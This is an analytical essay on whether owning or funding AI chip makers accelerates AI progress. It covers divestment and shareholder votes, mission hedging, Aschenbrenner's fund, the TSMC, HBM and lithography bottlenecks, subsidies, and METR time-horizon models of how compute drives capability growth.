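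Hauke Hillebrandt, a researcher on philanthropy, argues that large-scale divestment is a poor use of money. Even if each dollar given up removed $10 of output, closing a $10 trillion industry such as fossil fuels would cost $1 trillion, and there are better ways to spend that on climate change. This is a good objection to a large campaign but a weaker one to a person selling a few shares at almost no cost, although the hour it takes to choose a different fund may well be worth more than the effect.

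### Stigma and shareholder votes

Divestment could also affect an industry without moving its share prices. When a university announces that it has sold its shares in an industry for moral reasons, politicians may find it easier to regulate that industry, and graduates may be less willing to work there. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) lists making a political statement among the usual reasons for divesting. Studies of share prices don't measure these effects, so they can't rule them out. But the effects depend on publicity, so an individual who quietly sells some Nvidia shares won't produce them.

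Selling also means giving up a vote, usually to someone who cares less about the problem. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compare selling with voting in a model of polluting companies. A company can prevent damage *h* by spending *d*, and society gains if *h* is greater than *d*. Each shareholder puts some weight λ, between 0 and 1, on other people's welfare. Someone who owns a fraction *f* of the company will vote for the clean-up if

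$$\lambda (h-d) > f d$$

Suppose a measure costs a company $1 billion and prevents $3 billion of damage. A shareholder with a millionth of the company loses $1,000, while society gains a net $2 billion. The shareholder will therefore vote for the measure if they value a dollar to society at more than one two-millionth of a dollar to themselves. If most shareholders care about other people even slightly, voting gives the best result for society.

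In the model, selling shares works less well than voting them, because investors who care only about money buy the shares that others sell, and only people who care a great deal find it worth selling. Selling can even do harm by pushing companies into a clean-up that costs more than the damage. But if most shareholders are entirely selfish, voting achieves nothing and selling may achieve something.

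Broccardo and colleagues assume that shareholder votes are binding and that everyone knows how much damage a company does. Nobody knows this for AI chips, and many shareholders think faster AI is a benefit. A chip maker that wanted to reduce the world's compute would also have to sell less, whereas a polluter can fit a filter and keep selling the same product. Shareholders are therefore much more likely to support conditions on sales, such as checks on where chips are located or closer scrutiny of customers, than a cap on output.

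Such votes can succeed. Broccardo and colleagues note that 20 per cent of environmental and social proposals won a majority in 2021, up from 3 per cent in 2016. An activist also doesn't need many shares. Under the American rules that Roth Tran described, holding $2,000 of a company's stock for a year was enough to put a proposal to a vote.

### Index funds and venture capital

An index fund buys shares in the companies in a market in proportion to their value. A saver who puts $10,000 into a fund with a tenth of its money in chip makers buys $1,000 of their shares from other investors. If half a cent of each dollar reaches the companies, they gain $5. The fund's manager normally casts the votes, so a saver who wants to influence chip makers should probably pay more attention to how the fund votes than to which shares it holds.

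A venture investor's money goes directly to the start-up, and its effect depends on whether others would have invested instead. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund a profitable project rarely stops it, because other investors will step in, while funding an unprofitable one can make it happen. If a chip start-up has more offers than it can accept, a $1 million investment might add only $50,000 to what it raises. If the start-up would otherwise have closed, the investment adds the full $1 million. The same sum in the index fund would add about $500, so the venture investment has 100 to 2,000 times the effect.

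These figures are illustrative, but research suggests the same conclusion. A review cited by Broccardo and colleagues found that divestment had little or no lasting effect on the prices of listed shares, though it could affect valuations and the cost of capital for other kinds of asset. The claim that trading hardly matters is therefore plausible for listed companies, but this evidence doesn't justify extending it to a start-up that is short of money.

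### Mission hedging

If buying listed shares barely helps a company, people who fear AI might do more good by owning shares in chip makers and giving away the profits. Roth Tran calls this mission hedging: holding assets that gain value when the problem the investor wants to fight gets worse. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer could buy tobacco shares, and would have more to spend whenever smoking increased.

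Let *U* be the good that one more dollar does, and let *r<sub>j</sub>* and *r<sub>k</sub>* be the returns on the objectionable asset and an ordinary one. Moving a dollar from the ordinary asset to the objectionable one changes the expected good by

$$E[U] \times E[r_j - r_k] + \text{Cov}(U,\, r_j - r_k)$$

The first term is the usual comparison of expected returns. The covariance is positive if the objectionable asset does relatively well when money is most useful. This requires the asset's value to rise as the problem gets worse, and a dollar to do more good when the problem is worse. An anti-smoking campaign that persuades one smoker in a hundred to quit meets the second condition, because it helps twice as many people if twice as many smoke.

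Hillebrandt extended the idea to AI, where the hedge would be shares in technology companies. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a donation does three times as much good if progress is fast. A chip fund doubles in value if progress is fast and halves if it is slow, while a broad fund grows by a quarter either way.

| | Fast AI | Slow AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by each dollar | 3 | 1 | 2 |
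| $1 in the chip fund becomes | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.25 |
| $1 in the broad fund becomes | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Good done by the chip fund | 6 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Good done by the broad fund | 3.75 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

Both funds earn the same on average, but the chip fund does 30 per cent more good because it has more money when money does the most good. Its advantage of 0.75 is the covariance in Roth Tran's formula.

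The purchase might also do harm by helping the chip makers. In the slow case, if only half a cent of each dollar reaches them, each dollar they receive would have to do 150 times as much harm as a donated dollar does good to cancel the advantage. That seems unlikely for listed shares. But if the whole dollar reaches the company, as it could in a venture investment, it would only have to do three-quarters as much harm as a donated dollar does good.

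The strategy suits few investors. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that it was "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and not an argument against divestment in general. It could also fail if AI went from useful to catastrophic within months, because a large gain in chip shares might then come too late to pay for any research.

### Why a diversified portfolio usually wins

The chip fund in the example follows AI progress perfectly, which no real fund does. If it still doubles or halves with equal probability, but has a correlation of only ρ with AI progress, its average score is

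$$2.5 + 0.75\rho$$

Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for charitable purposes, estimated this correlation in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*. Between 2008 and 2021, progress on AI benchmarks had a correlation of 0.17 with an index of semiconductor companies and 0.15 with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies across industries. With a correlation of 0.17, the chip fund scores 2.63, only 5 per cent more than the broad fund.

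An investor can easily make up that difference by borrowing. Dickens assumes that a hedge fund of AI shares returns 7 per cent a year with a volatility of 25 per cent, while a global mix of shares and bonds returns 5 per cent with a volatility of 9 per cent. Someone who borrows at 2 per cent to hold 2.78 times as much of the global mix takes the same risk as the hedger and can expect

$$2\% + 2.78 \times (5\% - 2\%) \approx 10.3\%$$

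a year. The hedger gives up more than three percentage points every year, so even if AI progress is fast, the diversified investor may have more to donate.

Donations may also gain less value from fast AI progress than the example assumes. Dickens compares a donor with a baker who has a 10 per cent profit margin and whose only expense is wheat. If the price of wheat rises by 5 per cent, the baker loses about half the profit, so protection against a price rise is very valuable. A donation to AI safety probably becomes only slightly more useful if AI progress is 5 per cent faster than expected.

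How closely a hedge has to follow AI progress depends on how much that progress varies. Dickens tried several measures of its volatility, which gave between 4 and 20 per cent a year, and compared hedging with the borrowed global portfolio:

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation needed for hedging to win |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | None that is plausible |

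Dickens thinks a correlation of about 0.5 is the highest anyone could hope for, and gives a 70 per cent probability that AI safety donors should not shift money into a mission hedge. The main exception is a donor who can't borrow. Someone who thinks the market underestimates AI may also want AI shares, but an investor with no charitable mission would have the same profit motive to buy them.

The correlations are now the weakest part of this case. They come from years when chip makers earned most of their money from phones, computers and games, and AI has since become far more important to their profits. If the true correlation is now above 0.3, hedging beats the global portfolio when AI progress is volatile enough. But chip shares already reflect the growth that investors expect, so they could fall even in a year of rapid progress if that progress was slower than expected.

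### Aschenbrenner's fund

Borrowing has its own dangers, as Leopold Aschenbrenner found in 2026. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that AI could match human experts by 2027, now runs a hedge fund called Situational Awareness. The fund seeks profit rather than a mission hedge, but its holdings show what an investor who expects fast AI progress may choose to own.

The fund borrowed heavily to invest in AI companies. In July 2026, its lenders demanded more money as its investments lost value, and it had to sell a large part of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). It lost 65 per cent after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 per cent for the year to September. These figures imply that it had multiplied its investors' money more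 than fivefold in the first half of the year.

A charity that borrows to hold a diversified portfolio takes much less risk than this. But if the portfolio is worth 2.78 times the charity's own money, a 36 per cent fall would lose all of that money, and the lenders would step in well before then. Dickens's advantage of three percentage points a year is therefore partly a reward for a risk that volatility does not fully measure.

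Large American investment managers have to report many of their holdings every quarter. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, Beren (2026) warns that the fund's latest filing shows only part of its position. These reports leave out cash, private companies and short sales (bets that a share's price will fall), so the 92 per cent drop in reported holdings doesn't mean that Aschenbrenner had lost faith in AI.

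In September the fund was buying again. International Business Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner Returns to the Market After Situational Awareness' Rout* (2026) lists three companies on which it had bought options, contracts whose value depends on a share's price. AMD designs chips, but Bloom Energy makes fuel cells that can power data centres, and CoreWeave rents out computing power. The fund also owns part of Anthropic. An investor who expects fast AI progress can therefore invest in electricity, cloud services or the labs themselves, and needs to own chip makers only if they will earn more than their share prices already reflect. These alternatives may do no less to speed up AI, since labs also need electricity and data centres to train models.

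### Profiting from a danger

Some people would refuse to own shares in chip makers even if they were certain that refusing changed nothing. In 1758, the Quakers' yearly meeting in Philadelphia told its members to stop owning slaves. Broccardo and colleagues note that the Quakers treated this as a duty that did not depend on any economic calculation. An investor may likewise believe that chip makers earn their profits by exposing people to a risk of death they never accepted. On that view, taking a share of the profits is wrong even if somebody else would otherwise have taken it.

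Estimates of the cost of capital can't answer this objection, because it isn't about consequences, but it may not apply here. A slaveholder personally wronged the people he held, while a shareholder who buys from another shareholder is much further from any harm. Someone who pays for an AI subscription gives money directly to an AI company, so anyone who objects to buying the shares ought to object at least as strongly to buying the subscription.

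Broccardo and colleagues think this kind of refusal suits products that investors consider sinful, such as tobacco, better than carbon emissions, which most investors only want companies to reduce. By that reasoning, people who want to abolish advanced chips have a stronger reason to refuse the profits than people who want governments to supervise them. Avoiding chip makers is fairly cheap for both groups. The investor with $100,000 loses the equivalent of about $24 a year, but would lose much more if chip shares beat the market.

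Mission hedgers can reply that they give the profits away to reduce the danger. That removes the personal gain but leaves a conflict of interest, which is a practical problem as well as a moral one. If a foundation with $100 million kept half of it in chip shares, a treaty that halved their price would cost it $25 million in future grants. Its staff might then find reasons to doubt the treaty, and opposition from a respected AI safety funder could do far more harm than buying the shares did. The foundation could reduce the problem by publishing its holdings and letting people with no say over its investments decide its position on chip policy.

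## Does more investment produce more AI chips?

Buying a chip maker's existing shares gives it almost no money, but a customer's deposit or a government grant can give it billions. Even then, the supply of AI chips may not grow for years, because each chip needs logic, memory and packaging, and the factories that supply them need machines that are slow to build. Investment that expands the scarcest of these can eventually add chips, but other spending mostly changes who gets them.

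### Why TSMC built slowly

TSMC increased its capital spending sharply in 2021, when the pandemic had caused a chip shortage and the company expected 5G to raise demand. Spending then stayed roughly flat, with falls in 2023 and 2024, even though cloud companies began to buy AI chips in huge quantities after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2025 TSMC spent $41 billion, 37 per cent more than the year before, and in January 2026 it planned to spend between $52 billion and $56 billion that year.

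Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery that this caution held back the whole AI industry. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, says a new factory takes two to three years to build. He expected the 2026 spending to add almost no output that year, a little in 2027 and much more in 2028 and 2029. On that schedule, a factory that TSMC decided against in 2023 would have been running by 2026.

Wei admitted to being "very nervous" about even this increase and said that investing carelessly would be "a big disaster". A foundry has good reason to fear building too much, because nearly all its costs come from building and equipping factories, and those costs continue when the machines are idle. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion and lasts five years, or $4 billion a year. In a good year, it sells $12 billion of wafers and spends $2 billion on materials and power, which leaves a profit of $6 billion. If orders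 halve and spare capacity across the industry pushes prices down by 40 per cent, the result in billions of dollars is

$$12 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 - 2 \times 0.5 - 4 = -1.4$$

Spare capacity would also lower the price of everything else TSMC makes, which matters more to a company with about 90 per cent of the market than to a small rival.

Thompson considers TSMC's caution rational but thinks it passes the risk to the cloud companies, which lose sales when they can't get enough chips. Thompson thinks competition would help, because if Intel or Samsung could take TSMC's customers, TSMC would have to build more factories to keep them, and the rival's factories would add further capacity. Customers hesitate to switch because it takes years to get a chip working on another company's process, and the chip may turn out worse. If Thompson is right, a billion dollars that made Intel a credible alternative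 could add more chips than a billion given to TSMC.

By October 2026, TSMC had raised its budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the company's call with investors. It plans 13 more factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. TSMC hasn't given a figure for 2027, but analysts expect about $75 billion on average. The board's approvals for 2026 total about $146.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026), but an approval can cover several years of spending. Thompson's diagnosis still holds for 2027, because the money TSMC began spending in 2026 will produce little before 2028.

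TSMC can pay for all this itself and does not need another billion dollars from an investor. At the end of September, it held about $126 billion in cash and securities, twice the year's budget, and its operations were bringing in about twice what it spent on plant and equipment.

### How the shortage moved

In 2025, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited the production of AI chips more than logic did. Epoch AI estimates that the big American designers used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic, so a designer that needed more could outbid the makers of phones and PCs. It couldn't get more packaging or HBM this way, because AI chips already used more than 90 per cent of both. Thompson's argument about TSMC's logic factories therefore explains the shortages from 2026 onwards better than the earlier ones.

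Packaging ran short first, in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI relies on outside estimates of how many wafers TSMC could package each month with its CoWoS process:

| End of year | Wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |

Capacity therefore grew almost fivefold in two years. It more than doubled in 2024, when TSMC's total capital spending was falling. This suggests that a packaging line is much quicker and cheaper to add than a logic factory, and that investment in a step like packaging can raise capacity quickly.

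As packaging became easier to get, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the bottleneck. China had been a big buyer of HBM, and Samsung alone shipped about $1.4 billion of it to Chinese customers in December 2024. New American export controls then closed that market. Meanwhile, American designers were moving to chips that need more memory, and they took nearly all the supply in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

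Memory makers have responded with large expansion plans. In June 2026, SK Hynix said it would spend 1,100 trillion won (about $710 billion) in South Korea over the coming decades. *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) reports that even the new schedule won't meet the AI demand the company expects. The first production hall at Yongin should be ready by February 2027 (Han, 2026, *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*). In August, SK Hynix's board committed 54 trillion won of the total (about $35 billion) to another factory at Yongin and one at Cheongju (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자*).

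Some of this money will add little to the supply of AI chips. The Cheongju expansion includes flash storage as well as HBM packaging, according to TechNews' *SK 海力士砸 1,100 兆韓圜布局韓國！清州擴 NAND、龍仁打造全球最大 DRAM 基地* (2026). Yongin will make DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which HBM is built, but SK Hynix will have to decide how much of it to turn into HBM and how much to sell for servers, phones and laptops.

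Micron plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of the financial year that began in September 2026, and more in the second half. Most of the increase will pay for buildings, which have to be finished before machines can go in. According to 鲍's *美光电话会*, a Chinese report on Micron's September call with investors, the company's chief executive sees no point at which supply catches up with demand.

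Chip-making equipment is now scarce too. In June 2026, Wei said that TSMC couldn't get enough of it and that the toolmakers blamed a lack of parts, according to Wang's *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026). ASML planned to raise its capacity to make its main lithography machines by 30 per cent in 2027 and was considering another 30 per cent in 2028, which would bring it to 69 per cent above the 2026 level. In October, ASML said that this wouldn't meet demand in either year and that it was looking for ways to add more capacity in 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers are already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

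Manufacturers can also get more out of the machines they have. ASML sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers, and TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to the 3-nanometre process, which Nvidia's next generation of chips will use. TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for 3-nanometre. The latest 3-nanometre factory it has decided to build in Taiwan should start mass production in the first half of 2028. Conversions will add capacity sooner, but they reduce the output of 5-nanometre chips, some of which are also AI chips.

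### Where an extra billion goes

Suppose chip designers spend $35 billion a year on HBM, roughly the size of the market in 2025, and each AI chip needs $4,000 of it. The supply is enough for 8.75 million chips. One designer then raises another $1 billion and spends it all on HBM, but memory makers can't produce any more that year. If nobody else changes their budget, buyers are now spending $36 billion on the same amount of memory, and the price rises by about 3 per cent. The extra billion buys a thirty-sixth of the supply:

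$$\frac{8{,}750{,}000}{36} \approx 243{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

The designer makes 243,000 more chips, and its rivals make 243,000 fewer.

Now suppose the billion goes into a memory plant that takes two and a half years to build and then makes enough HBM for 125,000 chips a year.

| Year | Extra chips in the world if a designer buys memory | Extra chips in the world if the money builds a memory plant |
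|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 62,500 |
| 4 | 0 | 125,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 125,000 |

Someone who looked only at the first two years would think neither investment did anything. After five years, the plant has added 312,500 chips.

The memory makers receive the designer's billion as extra profit, but they hardly need it to build plants. Micron had $33.2 billion of free cash flow in the quarter that ended on 3 September, and it expects to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time. The higher price gives memory makers a reason to build, but prices have already risen so much that a further 3 per cent will change few decisions.

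The supply of HBM isn't completely fixed in the short run either. Memory makers can use some of their DRAM for HBM instead of selling it for laptops and phones. Micron says rising HBM prices have narrowed the gap in profit margin between HBM and ordinary memory, which implies that ordinary memory is still more profitable. A chip designer that offers more for HBM may therefore persuade a memory maker to switch some production to it, which would allow a few more AI chips but leave less memory for other products.

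The new HBM plant adds chips only if it can get machines and the other parts of an AI chip are available. If ASML has already promised every lithography machine it can make, the plant has to outbid another factory for one. If logic or packaging has become the scarcest part by the time the plant opens, there may be no chips to put its HBM in. A billion dollars might then add more chips if invested in a company that makes lenses, lasers or other parts for lithography machines, particularly a small one that can't pay for expansion out of its profits.

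### Sharing the risk of building too much

Micron has signed 26 long-term supply agreements, some running to 2031, under which customers must pay for memory whether or not they take it. Customers have backed the agreements with $32 billion in commitments, mostly cash deposits. Micron's chief financial officer says the agreements give the company enough certainty about demand to start new factories early.

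If a customer had made such a promise to the $20 billion factory, agreeing to pay the original price for half the output whatever happened to the market, the factory would earn $6 billion in the bad year. After spending $1 billion on materials and power and covering the $4 billion cost of the plant, it would have $1 billion left. A manufacturer that can't lose money in a bad year will be much more willing to build than one that expects to lose $1.4 billion.

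This makes a customer's promise different from an ordinary investment. Micron already has the cash, but a promise removes part of the risk that made TSMC cautious in 2023. Some of the factories would have gone ahead anyway, since memory is extremely profitable at today's prices. The agreements probably matter most for factories that will open around the end of the decade, because nobody knows what memory will sell for then.

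### Start-ups with and without HBM

Like the designer with an extra billion, a start-up whose AI chip uses HBM takes memory from other companies' chips until memory makers expand. It changes the world's compute only if it gets more or less computing power from each gigabyte than those chips would have. If it takes memory that would have gone into 100,000 Nvidia chips and gets 20 per cent more computing power from it, the world gains the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia chips, and if it gets 20 per cent less, the world loses the same amount. Investors who back a mediocre design could therefore slightly reduce the world's AI compute.

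The start-up may not get the memory. By September 2026, Micron had already signed contracts for most of the HBM it will make in 2027, and a start-up is unlikely to match the deposits that large cloud companies can pay. Investment in it may then fund engineers and a chip design that can't go into production until parts are available.

The American companies Groq and Cerebras have both made AI chips that keep their data in memory on the logic die itself, so they need neither HBM nor the packaging that attaches it. While memory is the bottleneck, these chips can add to the world's supply of AI chips by using logic wafers that would otherwise go into phones or PCs.

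But memory on the logic die takes up a lot of silicon. Groq's first chip held 230 megabytes, so it would take about 1,250 of them to match the 288 gigabytes of HBM in one Nvidia B300. Chips like this may need many more logic wafers to run a large model. If they use TSMC's most advanced processes, they will compete with Nvidia for increasingly scarce wafers, and the advantage of avoiding HBM will shrink.

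GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, made Groq's first chip on an older 14-nanometre process that today's leading AI chips don't use. A start-up that does this takes almost no manufacturing capacity from Nvidia, so money spent on its production increases the total number of chips fairly directly, provided the foundry has spare capacity. But an older process yields less computing power per wafer and per unit of electricity. For an investor estimating how many chips a start-up will add, where it plans to manufacture may matter as much as how good its design is.

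### What subsidies buy

A government grant adds chips only if the company wouldn't have built the factory without it. In December 2024, Micron signed an agreement for about $6 billion under the CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidizes domestic chip factories. Its free cash flow in one quarter of 2026 was more than five times that amount. Micron plans to pay more to its shareholders, mainly by buying back shares, from 9 December 2026. That is the second anniversary of the agreement, which suggests that the grant's terms limit buybacks until then. The limit may have kept some money in the business, but Micron no longer needs a grant to afford a factory. Its need for a grant may well have been greater in 2024, before memory prices soared.

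Subsidies can have a larger effect on where factories are built. TSMC expects its foreign factories to take nearly 2 percentage points off its gross margin in 2026 and 3 to 4 points in later years, because they cost more to run than those in Taiwan. A grant that covers the difference may lead TSMC to build a factory in Arizona that it would otherwise have built in Taiwan. While lithography machines are scarce, sending them to Arizona leaves fewer for Taiwan, so world chip production may not rise.

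Grants to a weaker competitor have a better chance of adding to the total, if Thompson is right that competition would make TSMC build faster. TSMC's behaviour in 2026 gives his view some support. Wei told investors that the company had no intention of leaving business to others, and it is discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project, if TSMC runs the plant. But TSMC also faced overwhelming demand that year, which would have been reason enough to expand.

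A subsidy can also bring forward building that would have happened later. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Howell (2026) says the rush to make HBM could end in overcapacity. If a subsidized plant opened in 2029 and pushed prices down so far that a rival cancelled one planned for 2031, the world would have more chips for two years but perhaps no extra chips after that. Those two years could matter a great deal to someone who thinks dangerous AI may arrive around 2030.

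### Measuring the response

Comparing investment with chip output would give a misleading answer, because both rise when demand rises. What matters is how much output responds to a higher price. Let ε be the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1 per cent. If buyers spend 1 per cent more, output rises by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \text{ per cent}$$

and the rest of the extra spending goes on higher prices. If ε is zero, as in the first year of the HBM example, none of it buys extra output. If ε is 1, half of it does, and if ε is 3, three-quarters does.

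For memory, ε has recently been small. Micron's revenue in the quarter to 3 September 2026 was 379 per cent higher than a year earlier. No memory maker can open factories nearly that fast, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices. Over four or five years ε should be larger, because the plants now under construction will have opened, so an estimate of ε is of little use unless it states the period it covers.

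Epoch AI's component data are a good start, but they can't yet show whether more investment produces more AI chips, because a rise in prices can look like a rise in output. TSMC doesn't publish the number of advanced wafers it makes, so Epoch AI divides its revenue by an estimated price. If the true price is 20 per cent higher than the estimate, the wafer count will be 20 per cent too high. For HBM, Epoch AI measures supply in dollars, using Micron's estimates that the market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. That would mean 94 per cent more memory if the price per gigabyte stayed the same, but only 50 per cent more if it rose by 30 per cent.

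Several kinds of data would help:

| Data | What they would show |
|---|---|
| Gigabytes of HBM sold each quarter, and the price per gigabyte | How much extra spending goes on memory and how much on higher prices |
| Wafers that each logic and packaging factory processes each month | How soon new money produces output |
| Capital spending divided by product, and between buildings and machines | How much of a memory maker's budget goes to HBM |
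| Deliveries of lithography machines to each customer | Whether a new factory adds machines to the world's total or takes them from another factory |
| A company's building plans before and after it receives money | How much it would have built anyway |

Companies treat most of these figures as secrets, but a government could require them from any company that accepts a grant.

The best test would use funding given for reasons unrelated to demand. If a government ranked applications for factory grants and ran out of money partway down the list, researchers could compare the companies just above the cut-off with those just below it. They would need to wait at least three years and check that the funded companies hadn't taken machines from the unfunded ones. So few companies make HBM or advanced logic that this comparison might work only for their suppliers, which are more numerous and may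 be where funding has the most effect.

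## Do more chips produce faster AI progress?

Extra chips can speed up AI progress directly by letting a developer train a larger model, run a finished model longer on each problem (which usually improves its answers), or serve more people. They can also speed it up indirectly by letting researchers test more ideas and find better methods sooner, which makes every existing chip more useful.

The indirect effect may well be larger, because experiments and other development work use most of the labs' research compute. It also lasts longer, because a lab that loses its chips can't train its next model but keeps what it learned from its experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that developers with little compute struggle both to run experiments and to build big models. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax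 and Z.ai combined.

### A model of slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts both effects into one model. It measures progress by an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, devised the measure and found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

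In the model, the horizon *Y* depends on how much computation goes into training, *C*, and on how far current methods make it go, *A*:

$$Y = F(A \times C)$$

If *A* doubles, a developer can train an equally good model with half the computation. Methods improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute *E*:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

A higher λ means that extra experiments help more, and a higher β means that new ideas get harder to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of methods is proportional to *E*<sup>λ</sup>/*A*<sup>β</sup>. If *E* grows at a constant percentage rate, this ratio approaches a constant, and methods then improve λ/β times as fast as experimental compute grows.

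Suppose a lab always splits its compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Both then grow at the same rate, *g<sub>C</sub>*, and the horizon grows at

$$g_Y = \gamma \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_C$$

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when *A* × *C* rises by 1 per cent. Inside the brackets, the 1 represents the direct effect of compute and λ/β represents its indirect effect. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year. OpenAI's compute grew roughly 3.3-fold a year, nearly the same rate as the horizon. That makes λ/β about 1, so the direct and indirect effects are about equal.

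Compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ was presumably constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the horizon, so the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share methods but took different amounts of compute to train. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line across a ten-thousandfold range, and a single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within families. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, because the line flattened slightly at the top and they tested only two families. If γ is falling, each further increase in compute will produce less progress than the last.

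The model's most debatable assumption is that finding better methods depends only on experiments, and not on how many researchers a lab has. This rules out a runaway in which AI systems doing research improve AI without extra chips. An appendix adds researchers to the model. In that version, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by 36 per cent instead of 50 if λ/β is 1, researchers count for 55 per cent of the search for methods and experiments for 45 per cent, and the research workforce keeps growing at compute's earlier rate.

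Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. They forecast that this slowdown would delay AI that succeeds at month-long tasks 50 per cent of the time from 2029 to 2033, and AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time by seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings in task length happen after the slowdown. If each doubling took an extra seven months, a milestone four doublings away would come 28 months late, and one twelve doublings away would come seven years late.

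The model can also tell an investor roughly what a batch of chips does. If labs permanently have a share *x* less compute than they would have had, but it keeps growing at the old rate, every capability arrives later by

$$7 \times \log_2 \frac{1}{1-x} \text{ months}$$

Losing 1 per cent of chips delays AI by about three days, losing half delays it by seven months, and losing 90 per cent delays it by 23 months. Adding 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $400 million and increase the world stock of 20 million by 0.05 per cent. If labs got their usual share of the new chips and the world stock stayed 0.05 per cent larger, AI would arrive less than four hours sooner.

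In a separate model from July 2026, a sudden, large loss of a country's compute delayed superintelligence by roughly one to five years, and by at most three if the loss came in the last year before superintelligence. Development never stopped permanently in the model, because new chips replaced the lost ones and methods kept improving.

### Why task length now doubles faster

AI has recently progressed much faster than the 2025 forecast allowed for. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's finding that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. At this pace it would pass a working month, about 167 hours, in 2027, two years earlier than Whitfill and colleagues expected even without a slowdown.

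For compute growth to explain the change on its own, it would have had to nearly double:

| Horizon doubles every | Compute growth the model requires |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold a year |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold a year |

If the price of computing power falls by 30 per cent a year, OpenAI's tripled budget for 2026 buys about 4.3 times as much compute. With that growth in compute, the model predicts a doubling every 5.7 months. On these figures, faster compute growth explains about a quarter of the acceleration. This is a rough estimate from one company's budget, but it would have to be very wrong for compute to explain all of the acceleration.

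Labs may have got more from their compute by using it differently. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argues that labs sped up by moving compute into reinforcement learning, which had been a small part of the total. If a lab's training compute triples in a year while the share for reinforcement learning rises from 1 to 30 per cent, reinforcement learning gets 90 times as much compute. A lab can make this shift only once, so the essay predicted a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. When the essay was written, the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year. By November it was still growing at about that rate, doubling every 3.6 months, so the predicted slowdown had not arrived.

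Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers another possible temporary cause, an unusually big jump in Anthropic's training compute. Anthropic charged about five times as much for Mythos as for its earlier model, which suggests that Mythos is about five times larger and that such a jump took place. In the Whitfill model, increasing training compute fivefold without changing methods produces as much progress as about eight months at the old pace. Anthropic could not keep making jumps of that size, so progress would slow afterwards.

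The acceleration seems to be real, at least on the kind of task METR uses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are weakest for long tasks. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the other 26.

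Progress on work that is hard to check has probably been slower. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 and warns that it may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

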